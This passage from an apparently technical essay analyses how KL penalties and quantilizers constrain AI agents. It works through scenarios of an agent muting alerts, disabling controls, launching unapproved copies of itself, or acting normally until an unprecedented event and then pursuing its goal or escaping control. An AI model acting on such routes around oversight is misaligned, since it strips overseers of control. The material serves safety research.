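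Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied the same difficulty with a different aim in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior and can't try anything out. It tends to overestimate the value of actions that the records don't cover, so most methods penalize it equally in every situation for departing from the recorded behavior. Singh and colleagues point out that behavior in real data varies more in some situations than in others. Almost all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. A good agent should copy people closely at the light and choose the best of what they do when merging.

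A maze experiment in the paper illustrates the problem. In the maze's narrow hallways, where a wrong step hits a wall, the recorded behavior always heads for the goal. In its wide rooms, the recorded behavior mixes random moves with a policy that heads away from the goal 80% of the time. Two standard methods, AWR and CQL, got stuck in the rooms because they stayed too close to the bad behavior there. With a weaker penalty, the agents hit the walls in the hallways. More generally, a theorem in the paper shows that if the learned policy needs to depart from the data by very different amounts in different states, even the best single penalty weight either permits little improvement or gives up the safety guarantee of doing no worse than the recorded behavior.

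Their remedy, ReDS, changes the penalty so that it approximates a *support constraint*, under which the agent must stay among actions that appear in the data but may choose freely between them. ReDS trains an extra model to find actions that are common in the data but lead to poor results, and lowers the agent's estimate of their value. In the maze it succeeded 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues also made four uneven datasets for a simulated robot navigating larger mazes, and ReDS beat the earlier methods on three of them. On a robot-arm task of placing an object in a tray, it raised the success rate from 6.5% with CQL to 15.1%. On a hard sorting task the rate rose from 6.1% to 23.1%, but on an easy version with much less uneven data it rose only from 31.2% to 31.4%.

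For Singh and colleagues, freedom in wide states is desirable. Their reward for reaching the goal is the real objective, and the rooms are wide because a wrong turn there does little damage. In the unprecedented surge, however, U omits the worst harms, and ρ is flat because nobody has faced the situation, not because mistakes there do little damage. A support constraint would allow all 1,000 plans, including the ten dangerous ones, so the agent would simply optimize U.

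The same penalty is too strong in the maze, where it holds the agent to mostly useless behavior, and too weak in the surge, where it fails to keep the agent away from harm. Adjusting λ can trade one failure for the other, but under a flat prior even an infinite λ only makes the agent choose at random, so it still picks a dangerous plan 1% of the time.

Later methods vary the strength of the penalty, but they differ in which states they give more freedom. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to set a separate weight for each state. They reason that an agent can trust its value estimates where data are plentiful and should stay closer to the data where they are scarce. This raised CQL's total score from 1,030 to 1,139 on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, and from 294 to 407 on a set of mazes. By this reasoning, the constraint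 should be tighter in an unprecedented surge, though tightening it can't help much if there is nothing informative to stay close to.

Work on language models has mostly gone the other way and loosened the penalty where the base model is unsure. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiply it by a measure of the base model's certainty,

(H_max − H(ρ)) / H_max,

raised to an adjustable power, where H_max is the largest possible entropy. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. The model's mistakes came at the few points where it had to handle the extra digit, and it was unusually uncertain there. With the new penalty, it learned to get these points right much more reliably than with the standard one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*,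 similarly apply a weaker penalty to the words and symbols on which the model is least certain. They report that a uniform penalty slowed learning, while removing it altogether made training collapse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also aims its KL constraint at the most predictable parts of the output.

These methods suit mathematics and code, where a checker covers most of what matters and the model needs room to find new solutions, but they would be dangerous where U omits serious harms. Under a flat prior, Vassoyan and colleagues' measure of certainty is zero, so the penalty vanishes. In the familiar surge, the entropy of ρ is already close to its maximum, so with a power of 1 the penalty shrinks to about 0.15% of its normal strength. Even if λ starts at 1, the ten dangerous plans then receive almost all the probability, compared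 with 0.0003% under the ordinary penalty.

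## How the description of actions changes the strength of the constraint

A uniform distribution gives every option the same probability, so it is undefined until someone lists the options. Suppose the agent facing the surge picks its plan from a menu of 1,000 equally likely tool calls. Committing to one of them takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence, as before. Now suppose the agent instead types a 20-character command using 50 equally likely symbols. Each such command has a probability of one in 50²⁰, so committing to one takes 20 · log 50, or about 78 nats. The command and the tool call may do the same thing, and both priors are uniform. The KL divergence differs only because the designers listed the options differently.

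### Keystrokes and competent plans

This dependence is the main reply to the claim that diffuse priors are dangerous in themselves. Suppose each of the 1,000 plans corresponds to one 20-character command and every other string does nothing. Let the ten dangerous plans have U = 1, the 990 ordinary ones U = 0.9, and doing nothing U = 0. With a flat prior over keystrokes and λ = 0.1, the agent types a dangerous command less than once in 10²⁸ attempts. It is this safe because almost every string does nothing, which also means that it hardly ever types a useful command.

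Designers have to lower λ to get any work out of this agent. The agent starts to act at about λ = 0.013, where it picks a dangerous plan 49% of the time, an ordinary one 2% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. A λ small enough to overcome more than 70 nats of junk also makes a difference of 0.1 in U decisive. With the same utilities but a flat prior over the menu of plans, the agent picks a dangerous plan only 2.7% of the time at λ = 0.1.

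A quantilizer handles the change of description better because it only ranks actions and ignores the size of the gaps between them. With q at about 10⁻³¹ over keystrokes, it draws evenly from the 1,000 working commands and picks a dangerous one 1% of the time. It does the same with q = 1 over the menu of plans, so a value of q that sounds reckless for keystrokes can be equivalent to the most cautious value for plans.

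Writing the menu also involves a lot of optimization that the penalty doesn't count. Narrowing all 20-character strings down to one of 1,000 working plans takes about 71 nats of selection, but this happens before the agent starts choosing. If engineers wrote the menu, they probably left out most of what they would refuse to do. If a planning program wrote it by searching for anything that raises U, the menu contains competent plans but no information about which ones people would avoid, so a flat prior over it lets the agent choose harmful plans with little penalty.

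Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes a much stronger claim. He considers a plan drawn at random from all possible written plans, with shorter ones more likely, given only that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast-running emulations of whole human brains. Bensinger expects that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because success at something so hard usually requires dangerous capabilities and becomes likelier if the plan also gathers resources and removes potential threats.

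The first of these reasons seems sound for hard enough goals, but the second doesn't show how common lethal plans are. Extra steps make a plan longer, and under this weighting every extra bit halves its probability. A plan that takes over the world may be more likely to succeed than a modest one and still be rarer among successful plans. Which kind is more common depends on the goal and on the language the plans are written in, and keeping the surge under control is a much easier goal than emulating a brain.

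### Duplicates

Even in a list of competent plans, the dangerous share depends on what counts as one plan, although the agent's options stay the same. Suppose one of the ten dangerous plans launches unapproved copies of the agent, and someone lists it 100 times, once for each server that could host the first copy. The list now has 1,099 entries, of which 109 are dangerous, so the dangerous share under a flat prior rises from 1% to 9.9%. It would be just over 50% if all ten dangerous plans were split into 100 entries each, and 0.01% if only the ordinary plans were.

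This problem doesn't arise if ρ is based on how often people perform each act. If engineers launch unapproved copies once in a million surges, the 100 variants have a total probability of one in a million. Duplicates inflate a plan's total probability only when the prior comes from counting entries. This inflation matters most if the agent helps write its list of options, since it could then make any plan more probable by proposing more versions of it.

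Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) studied the effect in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, using agents with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a flat prior. In their simplest example, two of three actions lead to the same state, so an agent that chooses evenly among the actions reaches that state two-thirds of the time. They then placed an agent in the bottom right corner of a small four-room world, with a reward in the top left, and gave it many copies of the action "Right". As the number of copies grew, a standard maximum-entropy agent stayed near its starting corner and failed to reach the reward.

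The remedy is to give the bonus for variety in results instead of variety in actions. In a deterministic environment, this amounts to merging all the actions that lead to the same next state. The agent learns which actions to merge by inferring, from the states before and after a move, which actions could have produced the change. With this correction, it reached the reward despite the duplicates. The same method could remove the 100 near-copies from the surge list, but only if the agent's record of the next state is detailed enough. Two plans that look identical on the service's dashboard may affect other users' systems differently, and merging them would hide the harm that U omits.

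A harmful step can also multiply the number of plans that work. In *The murderous shortcut*, Thomas Kwa (2024) imagines an agent that has to build a tower of toy bricks next to a clumsy human, who knocks it over if the agent has used any wobbly bricks. At each step the agent is equally likely to place a normal brick or a wobbly one, and has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of pressing a button that kills the human. While the human is alive, every brick has to be normal. Once the human is dead, either kind works, so the number of successful ways to continue doubles with each remaining brick. When the tower needs 75 bricks, more than 99% of plans drawn at random from the successful ones include the murder. Kwa treats this as a model of a quantilizer. He expects a similar effect if an agent copies itself onto 1,000 servers, because the copies give it many more options for what to do next.

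### Continuous settings

When a choice is a number on a scale, even careful removal of duplicates can't define "uniform". Suppose the agent must choose how often to send requests to a database that other services share, from 1 to 1,000 times a second, and more than 100 a second would crash it for everyone else. The designers could spread ρ evenly over the rate, over its logarithm, or over the waiting time between requests. U rises with the rate, and the quantilizer has q = 0.1.

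| Quantity with a uniform prior | Share of ρ above 100 a second | Chance that the quantilizer exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 90% | 100% |
| Logarithm of the rate | 33% | 100% |
| Waiting time | 0.9% | 9% |

If y is a function of x, the density of y is the density of x times |dx/dy|. A density that is flat in the waiting time is therefore proportional to 1/r² in the rate r, which strongly favors slow rates. The KL divergence stays the same if the designers convert both π and ρ to the new scale. The problem arises when they instead choose a new flat prior on that scale.

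*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay on an online forum, uses a classic puzzle of this kind, Bertrand's paradox, to criticize many predictions about the goals of future AI systems. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. The essay argues that the predictions have the same weakness, because they count possible goals without knowing the process that will select one.

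A reader of the essay objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The reply used an example from biology: hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs again and again. The reply also seems right to methodical designers of a prior, because counting the options gives weak evidence and knowing what generates them gives much better evidence. For an anchored agent, human behavior was supposed to be that generating process.

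### Merging outputs into actions

Language models choose *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, while the harm depends on the act that the tokens bring about. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, describe how the two levels fit together. Many outputs can trigger the same act, as when two differently formatted requests run the same database query, so the probability of the act is the sum of the probabilities of those outputs. Write the probability of an output y that performs the act a as π(y) = π(a) · π(y|a), and do the same for ρ. The log of π(y)/ρ(y) then splits into two parts, and averaging over what the agent does gives

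KL over outputs = KL over acts + average KL within each act.

The last term is never negative, so merging outputs into acts cannot raise the KL divergence. A budget of B nats on outputs therefore also limits the agent to B nats on acts. The quantilizer's limit applies to acts too. If no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ρ, then no act does either, because an act's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs.

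The term within each act measures changes of wording. An agent that always adds servers, but settles on one of 100 equally likely ways of phrasing the request, diverges by 4.6 nats over outputs and zero over acts. In the unprecedented surge, 4.6 nats is also enough to move all the probability onto the ten dangerous plans. A token-level budget doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a distance that accounts for how similar tokens are in meaning, and reports better results than KL penalties on summarization and dialogue. Those tasks reward good writing, though, and the results don't show that such a distance separates harmless acts from harmful ones.

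Whether the bound on acts helps depends on the *total* probability that ρ gives to all the outputs that perform a harmful act. If that total is h, the agent can switch to the act with a KL divergence of −log h nats by keeping those outputs in the same proportions as ρ does. The figure of 78 nats for a 20-character command is therefore too high if other commands do the same thing. If the computer acts on the first five characters and ignores the rest, the act requires only 5 · log 50, or 19.6 nats. With a language model as ρ, designers would have to add up the probability of every way of phrasing the act, including ways they haven't thought of.

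A limit on each token adds up in a similar way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the standard identity that the KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token therefore permits 5 nats over a 500-token plan, which is enough for the dangerous plans under the flat prior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the same content can incur different total KL penalties under different tokenizers, and that rare words tend to incur more because they break into more pieces. Some systems correct for this by dividing the KL by the length of the output, but a constraint on the average token is even further from a constraint on the plan.

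Mu and colleagues show that if U and everything that happens next depend only on the act, the best policy keeps ρ's proportions among the token sequences that express each act. Training on tokens then has the same optimum as training on acts. In practice, the description of actions can still affect the result of training. The researchers trained a small language model to operate web pages by choosing from a menu in which every action had a code. When they reassigned the codes, its success rate fell from 85.0% to between 57% and 68%, and reversing the order of the fields in its input cut it to 19.2%. They kept the rewards and the reference policy fixed, so the best policy was the same throughout. In ordinary use, the reference policy is itself a language model reading the same input, so a new format can change its probabilities as well. Renaming a tool may therefore change ρ unintentionally.

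### An optimizer with a few bits of output

How much control a quantilizer has can also be measured in bits. An argument posted on the Alignment Forum in 2021, which the topic page *Quantilization* lists as *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, by the user itaibn0, concludes that quantilizers fail as a safety measure. It compares a quantilizer over random strategies with a perfect optimizer that can output only

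log₂(1/q)

bits. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, the information in a two-digit number. For q = one in a billion it is 30 bits, or a nine-digit number. The claim is that the two agents perform about equally well on any goal, give or take a fixed number of bits.

The proof needs an encoding in which short strategies are common. For example, each strategy could be a long string of random bits that a computer reads as a program, stopping when the program is complete and ignoring the rest. Any given n-bit program then appears at the start of one string in 2ⁿ. The proof would also work for a robot making random movements, as long as about one in 2ⁿ random strategies has the robot carry out a given n-bit plan, perhaps by walking to a keyboard and typing it.

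A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the optimizer. The best n-bit program makes up a share 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, and the quantilizer draws from the top 2⁻ⁿ, so everything it might pick scores at least as high as that program.

For the other direction, let a pseudo-random generator produce a fixed sequence of sample strategies. Each has a chance q of being in the top fraction q, so the first 10/q samples almost certainly include at least one that is; the chance that they include none is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. The optimizer can specify the first such sample by its position in the sequence. That takes at most log₂(1/q) + 3.3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to run the sample. This strategy is in effect a random draw from the top fraction, as the quantilizer's would be, and the optimizer will choose something better if it can.

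The post points out that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and generally weren't satisfied with that approach. If a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a narrow output channel, it should have the same problems.

The fixed number of bits weakens this conclusion for ordinary values of q. If the generator and the instructions take 50 bits, the proof compares a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to an optimizer with nearly 60 bits of output, and the two are too different for the comparison to be a concern. The result matters when log₂(1/q) is much larger than the overhead. Designers who use a flat prior over keystrokes have reason to choose q in that range, since a particular 20-character command takes 113 bits. A quantilizer with q small enough to be useful under that prior can also select a short program that does almost anything.

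A more basic limitation is that the encoding contains no human information. When ρ comes from human behavior instead, the first half of the proof fails, because a short harmful program no longer gets a share of 2⁻ⁿ for its length. Its share depends on how likely people are to produce it. The second half still works, because a generator can produce a sequence of samples from any distribution, but the optimizer then only outputs the number of a sample, and each sample is something a person might do. With q = 0.01, this amounts to choosing the best of about 100 human attempts.

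Choosing only from the ten dangerous plans takes 19.9 bits of divergence from the prior in the familiar surge and 6.6 bits under the flat prior. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can diverge by at most 6.6 bits, which is far too little in the familiar surge and just enough under the flat prior. So the equivalence holds for a prior without human information, and for any other prior that makes the harmful act likely enough, but it doesn't show that quantilizers fail in general.

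The same accounting limits how useful a quantilizer with a good prior can be. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) considers building one by sampling repeatedly from a model trained on human actions and keeping the best result. Gaining log₂(1/q) bits of optimization this way takes about 1/q samples, so 30 bits would take about a billion. Jermyn concludes that the agent would probably be nearly as safe as a human but not much more capable, and that optimizing harder would move it away from the behavior that made the model trustworthy.

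## Long sequences of actions after an unprecedented event

An agent that runs an online service makes thousands of choices in a row. The identity that adds up a text's divergence token by token, known as the *chain rule*, applies to these choices too:

KL over the sequence = average under π of Σ KL( π(·|hₜ) ‖ ρ(·|hₜ) ),

where hₜ is everything the agent has done and observed before step t. The average is over sequences that the agent itself produces, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) specifies. Situations the agent never reaches add nothing to the total, and a situation it always reaches counts in full, even if no person has ever been in it.

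Designers usually train the model that serves as ρ by minimizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖model). *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this version adds up a model's errors over the situations its teacher reaches, and here the teacher is human. A model can therefore do almost perfectly in training and still be wrong about every situation people have never faced, and the agent may spend most of its time in those situations.

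### Entry costs

The protection that remains depends on how the agent gets into such a situation. Suppose that ρ gives the 1,000 surge plans equal probability, so the ten dangerous ones have a total probability of one in a hundred. Suppose also that the agent can reach this situation only by first switching off the service's traffic controls, which engineers do once in 10,000 shifts. Under ρ, the probability of switching off the controls and then picking a dangerous plan is one in a million, the same as for the dangerous plans in the familiar surge. Doing both with certainty requires a KL divergence from ρ of at least 13.8 nats, 9.2 for switching off the controls and 4.6 for picking a dangerous plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks whole sequences would do both at most 0.01% of the time.

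An agent can't get around a constraint on its whole sequence of actions by moving to a situation where ρ is flat, because the actions that take it there count toward the same limit. This works only if the designers never reset the count. If each task came with a new budget of 10 nats, the agent could switch off the controls in one task and pick a dangerous plan in the next.

If the surge happens without the agent causing it, reaching that situation adds nothing to the divergence, and only the 4.6 nats remain. Cohen and colleagues make this explicit in how they define their KL constraint. It compares only the agent's actions with those of the base policy, taking the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so a strange observation adds nothing. Abilities the agent has from the start add nothing either. Humans cannot copy themselves, but an AI system is a set of files that its designers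 put on a server, so it can face the choice of whether to copy itself without first taking any unusual action.

If ρ gives the situation zero probability, an agent that has to act to get there never will, because its divergence from ρ would be infinite. If the agent starts there, ρ's conditional probabilities are undefined and the designers have to fill them in. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes that the chain rule holds whatever values they choose.

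An agent can also enter unprecedented situations gradually. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. They describe a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but leaves patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average divergence per step does little to prevent this, because the average stays small while the total grows. Without any penalty, the true reward was −599,000. With this penalty at its best setting, it was about −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. It rose to −48,900 when they instead penalized the divergence between *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

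### Quantilizing one step at a time

Drift is a more serious problem for a quantilizer that chooses each action separately. Suppose that ten routine steps, such as opening a port, muting an alert and copying a disk image, together launch an unapproved copy of the agent. Engineers take each step one time in ten, independently of the others, so they complete the sequence once in ten billion tries. If each step ranks highest on U at its turn, an agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 takes all ten with certainty. Each step becomes at most ten times as likely, but over T steps the probability of the whole sequence can grow by a factor of (1/q)^T. A quantilizer that chose whole sequences with q = 0.1 would launch the copy at most once in a billion tries.

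MIRI warned in its 2015 announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Carey treats an entire policy as a single action when applying the theory to games with many steps. Designers could instead make each step more cautious, but keeping the overall factor at 10 over 10,000 steps would require q = 0.99977 at each one. The agent would then discard only the worst 0.023% of what people do and would hardly differ from an imitator. Quantilizing whole sequences also limits useful behavior, because a long run of consistently good choices is as rare under ρ as a long run of harmful ones, and an agent limited to a factor of 10 can't reliably produce either.

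A KL penalty works better for sequences if the agent weighs total reward against total divergence. Suppose each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, and actions have predictable results. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) explains that the optimal policy then makes no sequence more than e^(H/λ) times as likely as it was under ρ. Multiplying separate limits for each step gives a much weaker limit of e^(H(H+1)/λ). For ten steps and λ = 2, the two limits are about 150 and 8 × 10²³. The tighter limit can fail when results depend on chance, because an agent may take an unusual action hoping for a good result, have bad luck, and then try another. For this case, Liu proves a looser limit, under which anything the agent does often must still have some minimum probability under ρ.

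Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, adapted quantilizers to *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which each action moves the agent between states with fixed probabilities. In this version, hidden costs belong to states, and an adversary like the one in Taylor's optimality proof chooses them so that they average at most 1 under the base policy. Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole cost on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor, so the agent maximizes

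average U − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_ρ(s),

where η is the weight on hidden cost. The largest ratio plays the part of 1/q. Because it covers the agent's time in a state over the whole run, it can't multiply from step to step. The method is also practical for small problems: an algorithm can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Kosoy's version assumes that harm depends on which states the agent visits, not on the order of its actions, and that the base policy does little harm on average. If the agent starts in a state that no human has been in, Z_ρ describes what a model of humans would do from there, and the designers have no record showing that this behavior is safe.

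### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Designers want to keep the agent close to the trusted policy, but they can measure its distance only from a model of that policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent's closeness to the model does not limit its distance from the people being modeled (their Proposition 1). Suppose people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5%. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.005 nats, so the model appears very accurate. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, since it sometimes does what they never do. With a divergence of 0.21 nats from the model, the agent could raise the probability of the action to 10%.

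This isn't a reason to prefer total variation distance, another common measure, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. Cohen and colleagues show that when an agent maximizes U under a limit on this distance, only actions that are optimal for U gain probability, even if the base policy imitates humans perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

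Their main theorem, "Little constraint in novel situations", is about a *Bayesian imitator*, a model that starts with a large collection of candidate models of the human and gives each a prior weight. After each observed human action, it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the action well and lowers the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

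The candidates in the theorem are all the programs that could generate behavior, and an n-bit program has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ. Predicting with these candidates and weights is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method that formalizes the preference for simple explanations. An *event* E is any condition on the history so far, and it is *unprecedented* if the history has never met that condition before. For the online service, E might be "traffic has exceeded ten million requests a second".

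### How the proof works

For any program that models the engineers, there is a second program that does the same until E happens and pursues U from then on. The second program describes an engineer who behaves normally for years, then does whatever serves the most requests once traffic passes ten million a second. Nobody would expect this of a real engineer, but records of how engineers behave at lower traffic provide no evidence against it.

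The second program is longer than the first by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vρ) + d bits.

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The first two terms cover the utility function and the event E. A search finds the policy that takes over after E by looking for one whose expected utility exceeds a target v, which can be any value below the maximum. The search's stopping rule requires the number vρ, which is v multiplied by the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that connects these parts.

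Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until E, so data from before E can't change this ratio. The same construction works for every candidate model of the engineers. Programs that switch to pursuing U therefore hold at least a share w = 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens, however much data the imitator has seen.

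The cost to the agent follows in one line. Let π be the policy that pursues U after E. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average in which π has a weight of at least w, so for every sequence of actions,

ρ(sequence) ≥ w · π(sequence), and therefore log( π(sequence)/ρ(sequence) ) ≤ log(1/w).

The KL divergence is the average of the left side of the second inequality, so it is at most log(1/w), regardless of the length of the sequence. If the extra code takes 30 bits, w is about one in a billion and the agent needs a total of at most 20.8 nats, or about 0.002 nats per step over 10,000 steps.

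Nearly all of this falls due at the beginning. Suppose the ordinary models of an engineer give each of the agent's actions a probability of one in ten. The switching programs predicted these actions with certainty, so each action multiplies their odds by ten. After nine actions they hold about half of the weight, and the agent has used 20.1 of its 20.8 nats. After that, the imitator expects the agent to go on pursuing U, and doing so is almost free. (The language model that Cohen and colleagues trained to play a teacher also spent much of its budget early.)

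The total stays low because the imitator treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the human. If its weights stayed fixed from E onward, each action would add about 2.3 nats to the total, and 10,000 actions would add about 23,000.

The theorem as printed gives the limit as Δ/log 2, which is 43.3 nats for 30 bits if the logarithm is natural. The proof supports a smaller limit of Δ · ln 2, or 20.8 nats, because one bit equals ln 2 nats. The printed limit still holds, but it is about twice as large as necessary.

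### What a budget or a quantilizer can still prevent

As in the familiar surge, a budget too small for the full move still allows part of it. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of exactly one in a billion, an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can switch about 51% of the time, while a quantilizer over whole policies with q = 0.01 can switch at most about one time in ten million. But w is only a minimum, because the imitator also gives some weight to many other programs that switch at other events or pursue other harmful goals. The theorem sets no upper limit on their total weight.

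With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on how long the agent runs. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the switch is at most 2.08 units of U. If U can't exceed 1 over the agent's lifetime, the agent has no reason to accept a penalty that large. But if U is a running total and the switch adds 0.001 at every step, the gain offsets the maximum penalty after 2,080 steps and exceeds it from then on.

The agent doesn't have to bring about E either. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can imitate the base policy until something unprecedented happens and only then start to optimize. By the chain rule, it uses none of its budget while it waits, so the amount of budget needed to bring about E doesn't matter when new events happen without the agent's help.

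### Why more data helps so slowly

More data rules out some switching programs. For example, once engineers have handled ten million requests a second and behaved well, a program that switches at ten million has made false predictions and loses its weight. The agent then has to wait for a new event, and the simplest new event takes longer to describe as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month.

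Their Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies only on the passing of time, because "this is step T" is an unprecedented event when step T arrives. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, and there is always a later step with such a number.

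Such a number might be too far ahead for any real agent to reach. But the cost still grows slowly for an agent that can't wait long, because the next power of two is never further off than the number of steps already taken. A program can specify 2ⁿ with a fixed amount of code plus n, which takes about five bits after a billion steps and six after a billion billion. Squaring the length of the record adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to this part of the cost.

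People have met many unprecedented events and hardly ever responded by abandoning their usual behavior. A Bayesian imitator learns this pattern and gives more weight to programs that describe consistently decent people. But each of these programs also has a version with an exception at E, which fits the data so far equally well and is only Δ bits longer. Learning the pattern can therefore reduce the weight of the exceptions to 2^(−Δ), but no further. Cohen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars have a related practical problem, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring despite enormous datasets. In later work, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a design whose optimizer triggers no simple kind of event before a human mentor has done so.

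### A prior that favors simple policies

The imitator in the theorem uses a program-length prior rather than a uniform one. Under a uniform prior over 1,000 plans at every step, committing to one plan per step for 10,000 steps produces a KL divergence of 69,000 nats, whether or not the plans follow a simple rule. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 units of U per step, so an agent that gains only 0.001 per step would never do it. Under the program-length prior, the divergence might be 20.8 nats if a short program generates the sequence, but it could still be tens of thousands if the sequence has no pattern.

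This is bad for safety because "find whatever raises U the most" is a short instruction, even when following it requires elaborate plans. The equivalence between quantilizers and optimizers with a few bits of output relied on a similar encoding, but without human data. Here the imitator may have learned from any amount of human behavior, and that data constrains the agent until E happens.

### How far the assumptions hold

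No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that it models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there should worry anyone building ever better imitators. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. But besides a general preference for simplicity, the proof requires that the model give real weight to "normal until E, then pursue U" and update on the agent's own actions. A real network could give this pattern much less weight than the theorem requires, or much more.

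The figure of 30 bits is also a low estimate, which favors the agent. After a long history, vρ is extremely small. If the imitator gave the history a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), then specifying vρ closely enough to get within 0.1% of the best possible utility would alone take about 30 bits, 20 for the exponent and 10 for the precision. The term d also has to cover a search over policies, though Cohen and colleagues describe it as small. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. An agent with a lifetime budget of 20 nats could then switch only about 3% of the time, assuming the imitator gave the switch only the minimum weight. But a lifetime budget of 20 nats leaves little room for useful improvements over a long run. If the designers instead allowed 0.01 nats per step, the agent would have 1,000 nats after 100,000 steps, more than enough to switch for certain.

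The utility function has to be simple too. If U were a learned reward model with a billion parameters, K(U) could be billions of bits, and the limit would be useless. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent observes its rewards and that U adds them up. Adding takes very little code, no matter how complicated the process that produces the rewards. Counting served requests in the surge is also simple.

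Even if all of this holds, the theorem shows only that the constraint allows the agent a policy with nearly the highest possible expected utility, not that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues add that assumption, and describe a case where it seems plausible, in which the agent could get the maximum reward forever by escaping human control and setting its own reward, no safer policy comes close, and the agent is clever enough to realize this. If 190 ordinary plans also serve every request, near-maximal utility is compatible with good behavior, and an agent that switches to pursuing U may do no harm. The theorem is most worrying for open-ended goals, where more control over the world always allows a little more U.

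## What a human-derived prior says about acts no human could perform

The ideal Bayesian imitator predicts what people would do next. When no human could perform the act, designers have to define "what a human would do" before they can train a model to predict it. It could mean what a person would do in the AI's position, what a person would advise the AI to do, or what people do in the nearest human situation. Each reading gives a different base distribution, and the choice between them can easily matter more than a change in q or λ.

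### Copying oneself

Suppose the agent that runs the online service could meet a surge by launching a copy of itself on a second server. Nobody has ever been a set of files that could do this, so on the literal reading there are no cases to count and ρ is undefined. A language model will still produce an answer if a prompt describes the situation, but the guarantee behind that answer is very weak. In a short note, Carey treats a model like GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. The reason is that

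P(harm | prompt) = P(prompt and harm) / P(prompt) ≤ P(harm) / P(prompt).

If people would write a particular prompt once in a billion texts, harmful text could be up to a billion times as common after that prompt as in human writing overall. This ratio has no upper limit for a prompt that nobody would ever write.

The second reading does have an answer, because designers can ask people whether the agent should copy itself. Advisers can consider an act nobody has performed, so their answers contain information that no log of behavior could. But the answers would depend on who gave them, since a security engineer would probably say no and a sales manager might say yes. Advice is also worse than demonstrations at making up for omissions in U. People at work avoid many harms out of habit, without being able to list them, whereas advisers mostly guard against harms they have thought of, which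 the designers could have put into U themselves.

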